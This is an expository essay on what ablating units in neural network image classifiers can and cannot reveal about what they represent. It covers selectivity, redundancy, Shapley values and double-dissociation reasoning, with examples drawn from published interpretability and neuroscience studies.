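# What ablation can and cannot show about what a neural network perceives

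## What it means to ask what a classifier sees

Ablation is the removal of one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Neuroscientists reason this way from brain lesions. Researchers also use ablation to study artificial neural networks, which are well suited to it because researchers can switch off any element, run the network again, and then switch the element back on. Many of their experiments concern image classifiers, networks that take an image and return only scores for a fixed list of labels, such as "basketball" or "wig". To find out what the network has registered in a picture beyond the label with the highest score, researchers have to infer it from how the scores change when something inside the network changes. How far that inference can go depends partly on what "registers", "sees" or "perceives" could mean for a classifier.

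### From pixels to a label

Take a photograph of a face. For the classifier it is a grid of numbers, three per pixel, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. A common design for handling such a grid is the convolutional neural network, which Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces back to Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries about the visual cortex of cats. The first layer of the network holds a set of filters, each of them a small block of numbers called weights. The network slides every filter across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

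a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are pixel values, the w's are the filter's weights, and b is a fixed offset. The result, a, is an activation. One filter's activations at all positions make up a feature map, a grid with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the map, so the exact position of the pattern matters less. The next layer takes these maps as input and repeats the process with its own filters.

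The survey *What you need to know about the state-of-the-art computational models of object-vision* (2014) follows one photograph of a face through a network of this kind. The five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, and each filter produces its own map of the face. Units in deeper layers draw on larger areas of the picture. According to Lindsay, the earliest filters respond to something like oriented stripes, while later ones respond to parts of objects and eventually to more complete things such as faces. The layers after the convolutional ones are not arranged as maps. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a closely related network in which the next two layers have 4,096 units each and the last has 1,000, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. A final formula turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities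 that add up to one.

The network learns its filters from many labelled images, as training adjusts the weights so that the correct label scores higher. Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, point out that this procedure does not enforce any particular structure on the computations between image and label, which is why those computations need to be studied. A unit that responds strongly to faces can appear even in a network with no "face" label.

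A unit is one element of a layer, either a single neuron, whose activation is one number, or a channel, whose activation is a whole feature map. To ablate a unit, the experimenter feeds in an image, replaces the unit's activation with zero (or with its average over many images, or its value on some other image), and lets the later layers compute the labels. The weights don't change. Overriding, which researchers also call clamping, driving or steering, is the same operation with a value the experimenter chooses, usually a high one.

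Suppose the score for "wig" depends on only three units, with activations 6, 2 and 1 and weights 0.5, 1 and −1. The score is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. Suppose the unit with activation 6 responds to faces. Ablating it to zero lowers the score to 1, and overriding it at 20 raises the score to 11. In a real network, thousands of units act on one another through several layers, but the result is still a label's score going up or down. The drop from 4 to 1 fits two explanations equally well: the network no longer registers the face at all, or it still registers the face through other units and has lost only one reason for answering "wig".

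### What a patient can add

Experimenters who intervene in a human brain can ask the person what happened. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in a 26-year-old man with epilepsy for clinical reasons, some of them along the fusiform gyri on the underside of his brain. In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) first recorded from these electrodes. Several neighbouring sites, in a region that corresponds to the fusiform face area, responded selectively to faces, and a site nearby responded preferentially to colour. They then stimulated individual sites with a weak current while the man looked at various objects.

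According to the team's account for young readers, *How Can We Trick the Brain Into Seeing Rainbows and Faces?* (2019), he was looking at a black box, a ball, a sheet of paper with a Japanese character on it, and the face of one of the doctors. When current went through the face sites, he reported a face on the box, the ball and the paper, and said the doctor's eyes and mouth changed. When it went through the colour sites, he reported a rainbow on all four. In the transcript in Discover's *Facephenes*, he struggled to describe the faces. On the ball he saw "an eye, an eye and a mouth, sideways", and when the experimenter asked what kind of face it was, he settled on some sort of cartoon character. He saw the face on the box for about a second, and then just the box.

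These few halting words contain information that no label score could. The man named the kind of thing he saw, some of its parts, its orientation, its style and roughly how long it lasted. He also told the team that he noticed no change in the objects apart from the added faces and rainbows. If he could only have pressed one of a thousand buttons, the same current might have moved his answer from "ball" to "doll", and the team could not have told whether he saw a ball with a face on it, saw a head in place of the ball, or felt an urge to press a different button.

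A classifier can only choose from a fixed set of labels, so it cannot give a description like the patient's. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, describe his case as causal evidence "based on a subjective report". When they simulated stimulation of face-selective sites in a network, they needed a separate image generator to produce anything comparable to his description. Models that join vision to language can at least answer a question about an image, and monkeys can choose between two images after stimulation, but a plain classifier can do neither.

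The patient's words leave open whether he saw a ball that had a face or a face laid over a ball, as Discover notes, though Schalk and colleagues say the faces were superimposed. He was also a single patient. A team that stimulated the same region in another person in 2012 reported distorted faces and no added ones, but it did not systematically test what happened to other objects. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020) describes a comparable case, in which a man under stimulation saw his own face distort in the mirror and reported a face while his eyes were closed. Only one of the three face-selective sites tested in him had any such effect, though the other two were only about a centimetre away. A site can therefore respond to faces even if stimulating it doesn't change what the person sees. Similarly, a unit in a classifier can respond to a feature without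 affecting the classifier's output.

### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "the network perceives a face" can mean four things. It can mean that the network's activations contain information about whether a face is present, or that the network uses such information to produce its labels. It can mean that some internal state stands for a face, and could do so wrongly when the image has no face in it. Or it can mean that the network has an experience of a face. Ablation cannot settle whether there is an experience, but the other three claims do not depend on the answer. "Perceives" can therefore be used in a purely functional sense, to describe what internal states stand for and how the network uses them.

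The claims about information, use and standing for something correspond to three criteria that Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, attribute to mainstream philosophical theories of representation. To represent a feature, a pattern of activations should carry information about it and influence the model's behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and the model should be able to misrepresent the feature. They take these criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, whose *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives a test for each. Harding wrote about language models, but the tests need only a network, a task and a middle layer, so they also apply to image classifiers.

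Information is the cheapest of the three to establish. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, to use an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), and nothing in the tree needs to represent its age for that to be so. For a classifier the criterion is weaker still than it sounds, because the raw pixels already carry all the information about the face that the network will ever get from that image. Researchers test for information with a probe, a small model that they train to read a property off the network's activations. Harding puts the reasoning in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let Z be the property (face or no face) and h the activations. The information that h carries about Z is

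I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

the uncertainty about Z beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss L, the usual penalty for confident wrong guesses, can never be lower than H(Z | h), so the information must be at least H(Z) − L. If half the images contain a face, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

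That result doesn't show whether any part of the network uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough apparatus, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond still wouldn't represent the word. Schalk and colleagues make a similar argument about brains. Other researchers had decoded information about non-face properties from face-selective regions, yet the box and ball looked the same to the patient when his face region was stimulated. They therefore caution against assuming that whatever scientists can decode also matters for behaviour. This caution seems right, although one man's failure to notice a change is fairly weak evidence that there was none.

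Showing that a network uses information about Z requires an intervention. In Harding's test, the experimenter reduces the information about Z that the later layers could read from the activations, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". The last condition matters because an intervention can also make the output worse by damaging something else. Suppose a language model has to supply the verb after "the man with the children", and the experimenter removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If the model goes from near-certainty on "is" to an even split between "is" and "are", it had been using that information. If it moves to near-certainty on "was", the output may be worse, but the verb is still singular, so the damage lies elsewhere. In a classifier, removing face information should hurt labels for which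 a face is a clue, such as "wig", but not "fire engine". If "fire engine" suffers too, the intervention probably destroyed more than face information.

Setting one unit to zero is a crude version of this test because, as Millière and Buckner stress, networks tend to spread a concept over many units and a single unit often helps represent several concepts. An ablation can therefore leave most of the face information in place while damaging information about something unrelated. Philosophers also distinguish the vehicle of a representation (here, the numbers in a layer) from its content (what those numbers are about). Ablation acts on the vehicle, so it does not directly test a claim about perception, which is a claim about content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies this distinction to a classifier that tells animals from objects, where finding out that the network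 relies on fur is a separate task from finding where in the network the information about fur is.

### Being wrong about a face

The criterion of misrepresentation is the hardest to test, and it may matter most for the question of perception. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts information, which in this usage is always true, with representation, which may not be. The patient's facephene is an example of misrepresentation, because something in his brain stood for a face while he was looking at a ball.

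Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all. A network whose activations carry no information about faces does not misrepresent them. A network misrepresents a face when its activations generally carry that information but, on a particular image, later layers treat them as indicating a face that is not there. The test is to correct the state and see whether the output improves. Harding's example is a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing only the internal state from "verb" to "noun" should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Similarly, suppose an image classifier labels a basketball "doll". If changing the state from "face" to "no face" restores the label "basketball", that would support the claim that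 the network had misrepresented something on the ball as a face.

Harding presents all three criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions, which is more cautious than Millière and Buckner's wording. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops one of them, misrepresentation, altogether. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. The 2025 paper replies that neither explains anything on its own, so the possibility of error has no place in a test for whether something is a representation. That may be a fair point about explanation, but without the criterion, experiments that override units would lose an important distinction. An experimenter who drives a face unit while the network processes a picture of a ball wants to know whether the network now wrongly registers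 a face or whether the extra activity has only raised the score for "doll". Without the idea of a false representation, the experimenter cannot state the difference.

Of the two standard methods, probing gives evidence only about what information is present, as Millière and Buckner say, while ablation can give evidence that the network uses that information, provided the damage is of the expected kind. Neither shows misrepresentation by itself. If a probe outputs "face" for a picture of a ball, the error may be the probe's rather than the network's. Ablation only removes activity, whereas Harding's test requires the experimenter to insert a particular content. Overriding the network's activity comes closer, because it can produce a candidate for a false "face" on demand, but the later layers may not treat the imposed activity as a face. When an experiment changes a classifier's answer, we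 therefore have to ask whether the change supports the claim that information about a face was present, that the network used it, or that some state inside the network stood for a face.

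## Removing units and reading the damage

In an ablation experiment on a classifier, the experimenter states a hypothesis, picks the units to remove, decides what to replace their activations with, chooses a measure of performance, and compares the damaged network with the intact one and with a control. Every step involves choices, and different ones have led researchers to opposite conclusions about whether a network needs its most selective units.

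### The procedure

Many claims about single units are never stated as testable hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that research on the inner workings of networks has too few hypotheses with concrete null and alternative outcomes. Researchers often find or generate the image that excites a unit most and name the unit after what the image shows. This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the image is typical of what the unit responds to and that the unit is responsible for some distinct part of the network's behaviour. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example of a unit that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. A method that computes the "optimal" image for this unit may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

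An ablation could refute a more specific hypothesis, for example, that removing a certain twenty units will lower accuracy on "wig" more than on "fire engine", and more than removing twenty random units would. The null outcome is that any differences are no larger than expected by chance.

To pick the units, researchers need a number for how strongly a unit prefers one kind of image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a selectivity index from neuroscience. They recorded each unit's average activation for every class of test image (for a channel, they first averaged over the whole feature map) and computed

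selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and r is its average over all the other classes. Activations in these networks are never negative, so selectivity runs from 0, for a unit with the same average for every class, to 1, for a unit that only one class activates. A unit that averages 6 on wigs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5.

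The index can mislead in both directions. A unit that carries a little information about every class scores low, as Morcos and colleagues point out. A unit that responds equally to only two classes out of a thousand scores almost 1, because the second class hardly raises the average over the other 999. The index also measures a preference for classes rather than for features. ImageNet has no "face" class, so a unit that responds to every face may have an unremarkable score. An experimenter interested in faces can instead show the network pictures of faces and of other things, and look for units whose responses differ reliably between the two. Neuroscientists find face regions with a brain scanner in the same way.

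Researchers usually remove a unit by setting its activation to zero. Morcos and colleagues also tried replacing it with the unit's average activation, found that this did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks (which sort small photographs into ten classes), and used zero from then on. The choice matters because some of the damage may come from disturbing the network rather than from losing the unit's information.

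Overall accuracy, the simplest measure, is the share of all test images that the network labels correctly. Per-class accuracy is the same share for the images of one class. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a large loss in one class may barely change it. With 365 classes, a loss of 50 percentage points in one of them lowers the average by less than 0.14 points. Neither measure changes if the top label for each image stays the same. If an ablation lowers the probability of "wig" from 0.9 to 0.5 and no other label gets more than 0.3, the network still labels the image "wig", and only a measure of confidence will show the difference.

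The experimenter compares the drop in performance after removing the chosen units with the drop after removing the same number of random units. If the experimenter chose the units because removing them hurt performance on some class the most, part of that drop was probably luck, so a fair test measures it again on images that weren't used to choose the units.

### Does a network need its selective units?

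Researchers had been describing and displaying selective units for years before Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks depend on them. They set one unit at a time to zero in a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They then compared the rise in the network's loss over the whole test set with the unit's selectivity. In the digit network the two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be bad for a network, and that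 studying them might be misleading. But they had not measured selectivity for features, and they left open whether their results would apply to it.

They also trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Removing units hurt these networks more than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks of identical design trained on the correct labels, those that did worse on new images tended to depend more on single units. Heavy damage after the loss of a unit can therefore mean that the network has memorised its training images, and doesn't by itself show that the unit stood for anything meaningful.

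Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance hides the effect. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, then removed single units. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and accuracy on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while overall accuracy always fell by less than 1%.

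With 365 classes, the worst-hit class will usually look badly hit by chance, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues made one by rotating the layer's activations, which turns the units into random mixtures of units, and then removing one mixture at a time. The worst-hit classes lost less than when real units were removed. In another test, the team removed the ten units whose removal most harmed a given class. That class lost more than 40 points on average, whereas removing random units made almost no difference.

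The two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the class most affected. This may be because an unselective unit helps a little with many classes, and the small losses from removing it all count towards the average. Averaging is probably not the whole explanation, though, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a loss of 20 points in one would lower overall accuracy by 2 points, which is hard to miss.

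A unit's selectivity also doesn't reliably predict which class its removal will hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the worst-hit class from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. The model was right for 38% of units from two networks that it had not seen. That is far better than chance, but for most units the damage fell hardest on a class other than the one predicted. Removing a unit can also hurt classes with no obvious connection to what it responds to. In a version of AlexNet for ImageNet, removing a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background hurt "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle".

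Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected to the method itself. An ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit in place, so it cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units at all. It can also miss a property that several units share. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training instead of damaging the trained network. They added a term to the loss that training reduces:

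loss = penalty for wrong answers − α × average selectivity

Training pushes selectivity down when α is negative and up when α is positive. An 18-layer network for a reduced version of ImageNet normally reached an accuracy of 51.6%, with an average selectivity of 0.35. With α at −1, its accuracy rose to 53.6% and its selectivity fell to 0.22. Selectivity could fall to 0.12, about a third of its usual level, before the gain in accuracy disappeared. A 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of about 20. Pushing selectivity up lowered accuracy in all the networks tested, and the 18-layer network's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5.

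To check whether training had only moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. These had also become less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they were about as selective as before.

These experiments show that a network can classify well without very selective units, but not that a network which has such units would still classify well after losing them. Ablation tests only the trained network, but this hardly matters to someone who wants to know what that network perceives, because they are asking about the units it has, not those it could have done without if it had been trained differently. The point about shared properties is more serious, because other units may make up for the missing one.

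Later work found that the answer depends on the layer and the stage of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, asked why networks learn selective units if they can do without them. They followed 50-layer networks as they trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all layers during the first pass through the training images. Within a few more passes it fell again, except in the last group of layers, where it stayed high. Suppressing selectivity from the beginning lowered the final accuracy, but suppressing it only after the first few passes made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a finished network are left over from a phase when they were useful.

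Their ablations fit this account. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random ones at every stage of training, but in the last group of layers it did more. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and damage in late layers. They measured the effect of removing one unit at a time, whereas Ranadive and colleagues removed more and more units together, which may account for the difference. The 2018 finding therefore still holds for early and middle layers and for performance averaged over all classes, but not for single classes or, it seems, for groups of units close to the output.

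### Ski resorts and seat belts

Two later experiments took selective damage as evidence of what units are for. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, which they had trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They first named each unit by comparing the image regions where its activation was in its top 1% with the regions that a separate model had outlined as snow, a tree, a head or another of 1,825 concepts. They scored each match by dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two regions covered. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, as well as parts, materials and colours, although the training labels named only places.

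Bau and colleagues then removed units from this layer one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal harmed accuracy on each class. The four units whose removal most harmed "ski resort" were ones they had matched to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They tested how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other places, a two-way test in which guessing gives 50%. The intact network scored 81.4%. Removing the four units lowered this to 64.0%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead removed every unit in the layer except those twenty, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts, but its accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. Results were similar for the other classes. On average, removing a class's twenty most important units left two-way accuracy for that class at 53.0%.

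Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on others, so luck in the ranking cannot explain these figures. They are good evidence that the network's ability to recognise a given class depends on a small part of the layer. The evidence that the network recognises ski resorts by their snow is weaker. The team chose the units by how much damage removing them did, and the label "snow" comes from matching units to concepts, where even a good match could have low overlap. The unit they matched to aeroplanes had an overlap score of only 9%, although it separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy. A unit that responds to any bright, smooth slope would probably match "snow" too, and removing it would reduce recognition of ski resorts just as much.

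The same team removed units from a network that generates pictures, where the effect was much easier to interpret because it was visible in the picture. When they removed 20 tree-matching units from a generator of church scenes, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the network filled in parts of buildings that the trees had covered.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, selected units by the images they responded to, rather than by how much removing them hurt performance. They also used AlexNet, but trained it on ImageNet pictures without labels, rewarding it for giving similar outputs to two altered copies of the same picture. They then showed it the kind of images neuroscientists use to locate brain regions, and found separate groups of units that responded selectively to faces,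 bodies, scenes and written words. To measure recognition, they trained an extra layer to assign the 1,000 ImageNet labels from the network's final activations, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five.

When Prince and colleagues set all the face units to zero, the network's recognition suffered most for several dog breeds and for objects that often appear with people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle". The ten worst-hit categories lost 53.2 points on average. Removing the scene units instead raised those same ten categories by 2.4 points, but impaired recognition of places and large objects. Removing the word units impaired recognition of insects, as well as "padlock", "wallet" and "dust jacket". The team identified the worst-hit categories on one set of images and measured the damage on another. As a control, they removed the same number of units at random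 from each layer and found no meaningful differences between categories.

The more strongly a category activated a group of units in the intact network, the more accuracy it tended to lose when the team removed that group. The average correlation between activation and the change in accuracy was −0.57. In one test, they silenced the face units in only the first five layers and measured the sixth layer's response instead of the network's labels. Its response to pictures of faces fell sharply compared with its response to other pictures. This is closer to evidence about faces than a lower score for "seat belt" is, because the team chose the pictures for having faces in them.

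### From selective damage to a dedicated part

Such results can seem to show that the network has one part for faces and another for scenes. Neuropsychologists have long drawn similar conclusions from brain damage, and they have names for the patterns. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) defines a single dissociation as damage to region a disrupting function A but not function B. A double dissociation adds a second region, b, where damage disrupts B but not A.

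A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate parts because the impaired task may just be harder than the spared one. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk but not run, since walking puts less strain on the knee. The ski resort result is a single dissociation, since the network failed on one class but maintained its average performance on the rest. A double dissociation, in which different damage produces the opposite pattern, rules out this explanation because one task cannot be both harder and easier than the other. Many researchers have therefore treated it as the strongest evidence for separate modules, even when the damage impairs both functions but one much more than the other. The face and scene lesions are a double dissociation in this sense.

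But networks without separate modules can also produce double dissociations. McClelland and Lupyan summarise the best-known demonstration, Plaut's from 1995, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. Some patients with brain damage read concrete words ("bed") better than abstract ones ("fact"), and others show the reverse. Plaut trained a single network to map a word's spelling to its meaning. Some connections ran forward from spelling towards meaning, and others formed loops that refined the meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the loops and depended less on the forward connections. Damage to the forward connections mainly hurt abstract words, and damage to the loops mainly hurt concrete words, although no part of the network was dedicated to either kind of word.

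Even if the forward connections and the loops count as modules of a kind, opposite deficits can come from the same amount of damage to just one of them. Malharin and colleagues tested a simpler network, with one layer for spelling, one for meaning, and loops within the second. They trained ten versions of it on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each version, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections between spelling and meaning. Abstract words usually suffered more, but at every level of damage some of the hundred copies did worse on concrete words. The only difference was which connections were removed. Damage to the loops hurt only concrete words, so the network did have some division of labour. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, similarly explain apparent double dissociations in a single-route network as the two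 tails of a bell curve. If enough networks suffer random damage, a few will show a striking deficit in one direction and a few in the other.

McClelland and Lupyan add an example in which the two kinds of damage have nothing in common. They trained a network to form English past tenses, both regular ("liked") and irregular. In one condition they removed 80% of its connections before training. In the other they left the connections intact but often deleted the regular ending from its training examples, as if the learner could not hear it.

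| Condition | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Few connections | 75% | 22% |
| Ending often inaudible | 38% | 97% |

The network doesn't have separate systems for regular and irregular verbs, though the usual reasoning would lead us to infer them from its deficits. The damage came before learning, so this is not quite an ablation, but it shows how little we can infer about a system from its pattern of deficits alone.

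The problem extends to models built on real brain connections. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to the network that links the thalamus and the cortex. They found that every conventional way of inferring function from lesions, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. However, a more formal method did recover which structures contributed to which functions in a simple network whose connections they knew. Experimenters who work on artificial networks always know the connections, so they are better placed than neurologists.

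Researchers can also remove units in any combination. According to Zavaglia and colleagues, the true contribution of each part of a system can strictly be inferred only from all combinations of intact and damaged parts, because the effect of one lesion can depend on another. For example, damage to a cat's visual cortex on one side impairs vision, and a second lesion in the midbrain on the opposite side can partly restore it. Eight brain regions have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but the 512 units in a single layer of VGG-16 have 2⁵¹², far too many to test, so researchers have to use samples.

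The bell curve objection does little to weaken the case for the face units. Prince and colleagues chose the units beforehand by their responses instead of searching through random lesions for a striking pair, and random lesions of the same size had no systematic effect. Plaut's explanation is harder to dismiss, and in a way it describes what they found. Their network has no built-in modules, and categories depend on the face units to different degrees, roughly in proportion to how strongly each category activates those units. Dog breeds depend on them heavily, which would be unexpected if the units were a face module. Prince and colleagues describe the groups of units as facets of one shared code. The double dissociation is good evidence that face units and scene units have different functions, but not that either group is dedicated to its category.

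### The sense of "perceives" that a deficit supports

A selective deficit supports the claim that a network perceives a face in one functional sense, which is that the network uses information about faces. The deficit must also meet Harding's condition that the output get worse in an expected way. The damage from removing the face units meets this condition fairly well, because it affects seat belts and cradles, which are often photographed with people, and dogs, which have faces.

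The deficit is only a list of labels, so it doesn't show what the units carried. They might stand, for example, for faces, for heads of any kind, or for a pair of dark spots above a third. A sharper test would compare photographs of seat belts with and without a visible face. If the units matter because they carry information about faces, removing them should reduce accuracy mainly on the photographs with a face. If accuracy falls equally on both, the units probably contribute something else.

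When an ablation causes no deficit, the result is even harder to interpret, because ablation can only reveal information that some label depends on. ImageNet has no label for faces, and the damage from removing the face units was visible only because its labels include dog breeds and seat belts. If the labels had all been bridges, fruit and furniture, removing the same units might have changed almost nothing, no matter how well they distinguished faces from everything else.

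## Redundant and compensating units

Even when a label depends on faces, removing a unit that responds to faces may not change the label. Another unit may already serve the same function, or later units may compensate for the loss. In both cases, an experimenter who relied on that one ablation would wrongly conclude that the unit contributed nothing.

### Two units where one would do

Suppose units A and B each respond to faces, and the next layer registers a face if at least one of them is active. If only one unit is ablated, the network still detects faces through the other. If both are ablated, it no longer detects them. Measured by single ablations, each unit therefore has an importance of 0, although together the two account for the network's whole ability to detect faces.

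The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, gives a different answer. Imagine removing every unit and then restoring them one at a time in a random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average improvement at the moment when it comes back:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

Here V is performance and S is the set of units already restored when unit i returns. A and B can return in two orders. A raises performance from 0 to 1 if it returns first and adds nothing if it returns second, so its value is the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5. B's value is also 0.5. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) point out in *Neuron Shapley* that this is the only way to divide up performance that gives no credit to units that never make a difference, gives equal credit to interchangeable units, and stays consistent when several measures of performance are added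 together.

A value of 0.5 doesn't show that the units are redundant, though. If the network needed both A and B to detect a face, each would also get 0.5. An interaction measure distinguishes the two cases by taking the value of the pair and subtracting what each unit contributes when the other is missing.

| | Either unit suffices | The network needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with A only | 1 | 0 |
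| Performance with B only | 1 | 0 |
| Performance with both | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |

*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) compares redundant units to the string players in an orchestra. If one player is missing, the others can usually cover, so each player has a small Shapley value, but the performance suffers badly if the whole section is missing.

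Trained classifiers show similar overlap. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed single units and pairs of units from a small network that classified handwritten digits and had 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing a pair could do more damage than the two single removals added together. For one pair, more than half of the sixes were classified correctly when either unit was removed alone but misclassified when both were removed.

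Two units may carry different information even if the network keeps its answer after losing either one and changes it only after losing both. Each loss alone may be too small to change the top label, while the two together are large enough. Suppose "six" leads the next digit by 1 point, and one unit adds 0.6 to the score for "six" when it detects a curved stroke, while another adds 0.6 when it detects a closed loop. Removing either unit leaves "six" ahead by 0.4, but removing both puts it 0.2 behind.

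In a large classifier, most small ablations have no visible effect. Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, by sampling random orders of removal. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters didn't change accuracy. We should therefore expect a null result from ablating a few units in such a network, whatever those units do.

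How much a null result shows also depends on how the network was trained. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons, with and without regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In the regularised networks, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 made no difference. Without regularisation, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy only to 50%, because more of the neurons contributed to the classification. If removing a neuron has no effect, that neuron is therefore more likely to be idle in a regularised network than in an unregularised one.

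In much larger models, researchers can remove a whole group of components at once. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They showed the models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. In cases where the intact model answered correctly, they removed a group of attention heads, components that move information between parts of the input. The group made up less than 5% of all heads, but without it, between 68% and 96% of the answers switched to the colour in the picture. When the question was about the colour in the picture, removing the same group changed at most 7.5% of the answers. The models therefore need the group to answer from memory, but that result alone does not show whether they need any particular head in it.

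### A network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single and multiple lesions in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders from a compressed version of the screen. The intact network scores 337 on average, against 148 for random moves. Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time, and had each damaged network play thousands of games. They then removed elements in combination and estimated Shapley values from a sample of about 70,000 such lesions.

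The two methods disagreed most about neuron 0, an output neuron that makes the player do nothing. Removing it hardly affected the score, but the Shapley analysis ranked it first. Cutting only neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, yet removing the whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections, did no harm.

This happens because one of the input neurons excites neuron 0, and neuron 0's connection to itself keeps its activity down. Without that self-connection, the input drives neuron 0 so high that "do nothing" beats every other action and the player freezes. Cutting the input connection as well removes this drive, and the score recovers. Cutting only the input connection changes nothing, because the self-connection already limits neuron 0's activity. The cats whose second brain lesion partly restored their vision showed the same pattern, but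 brains can reorganise after damage, whereas this network's remaining weights never changed.

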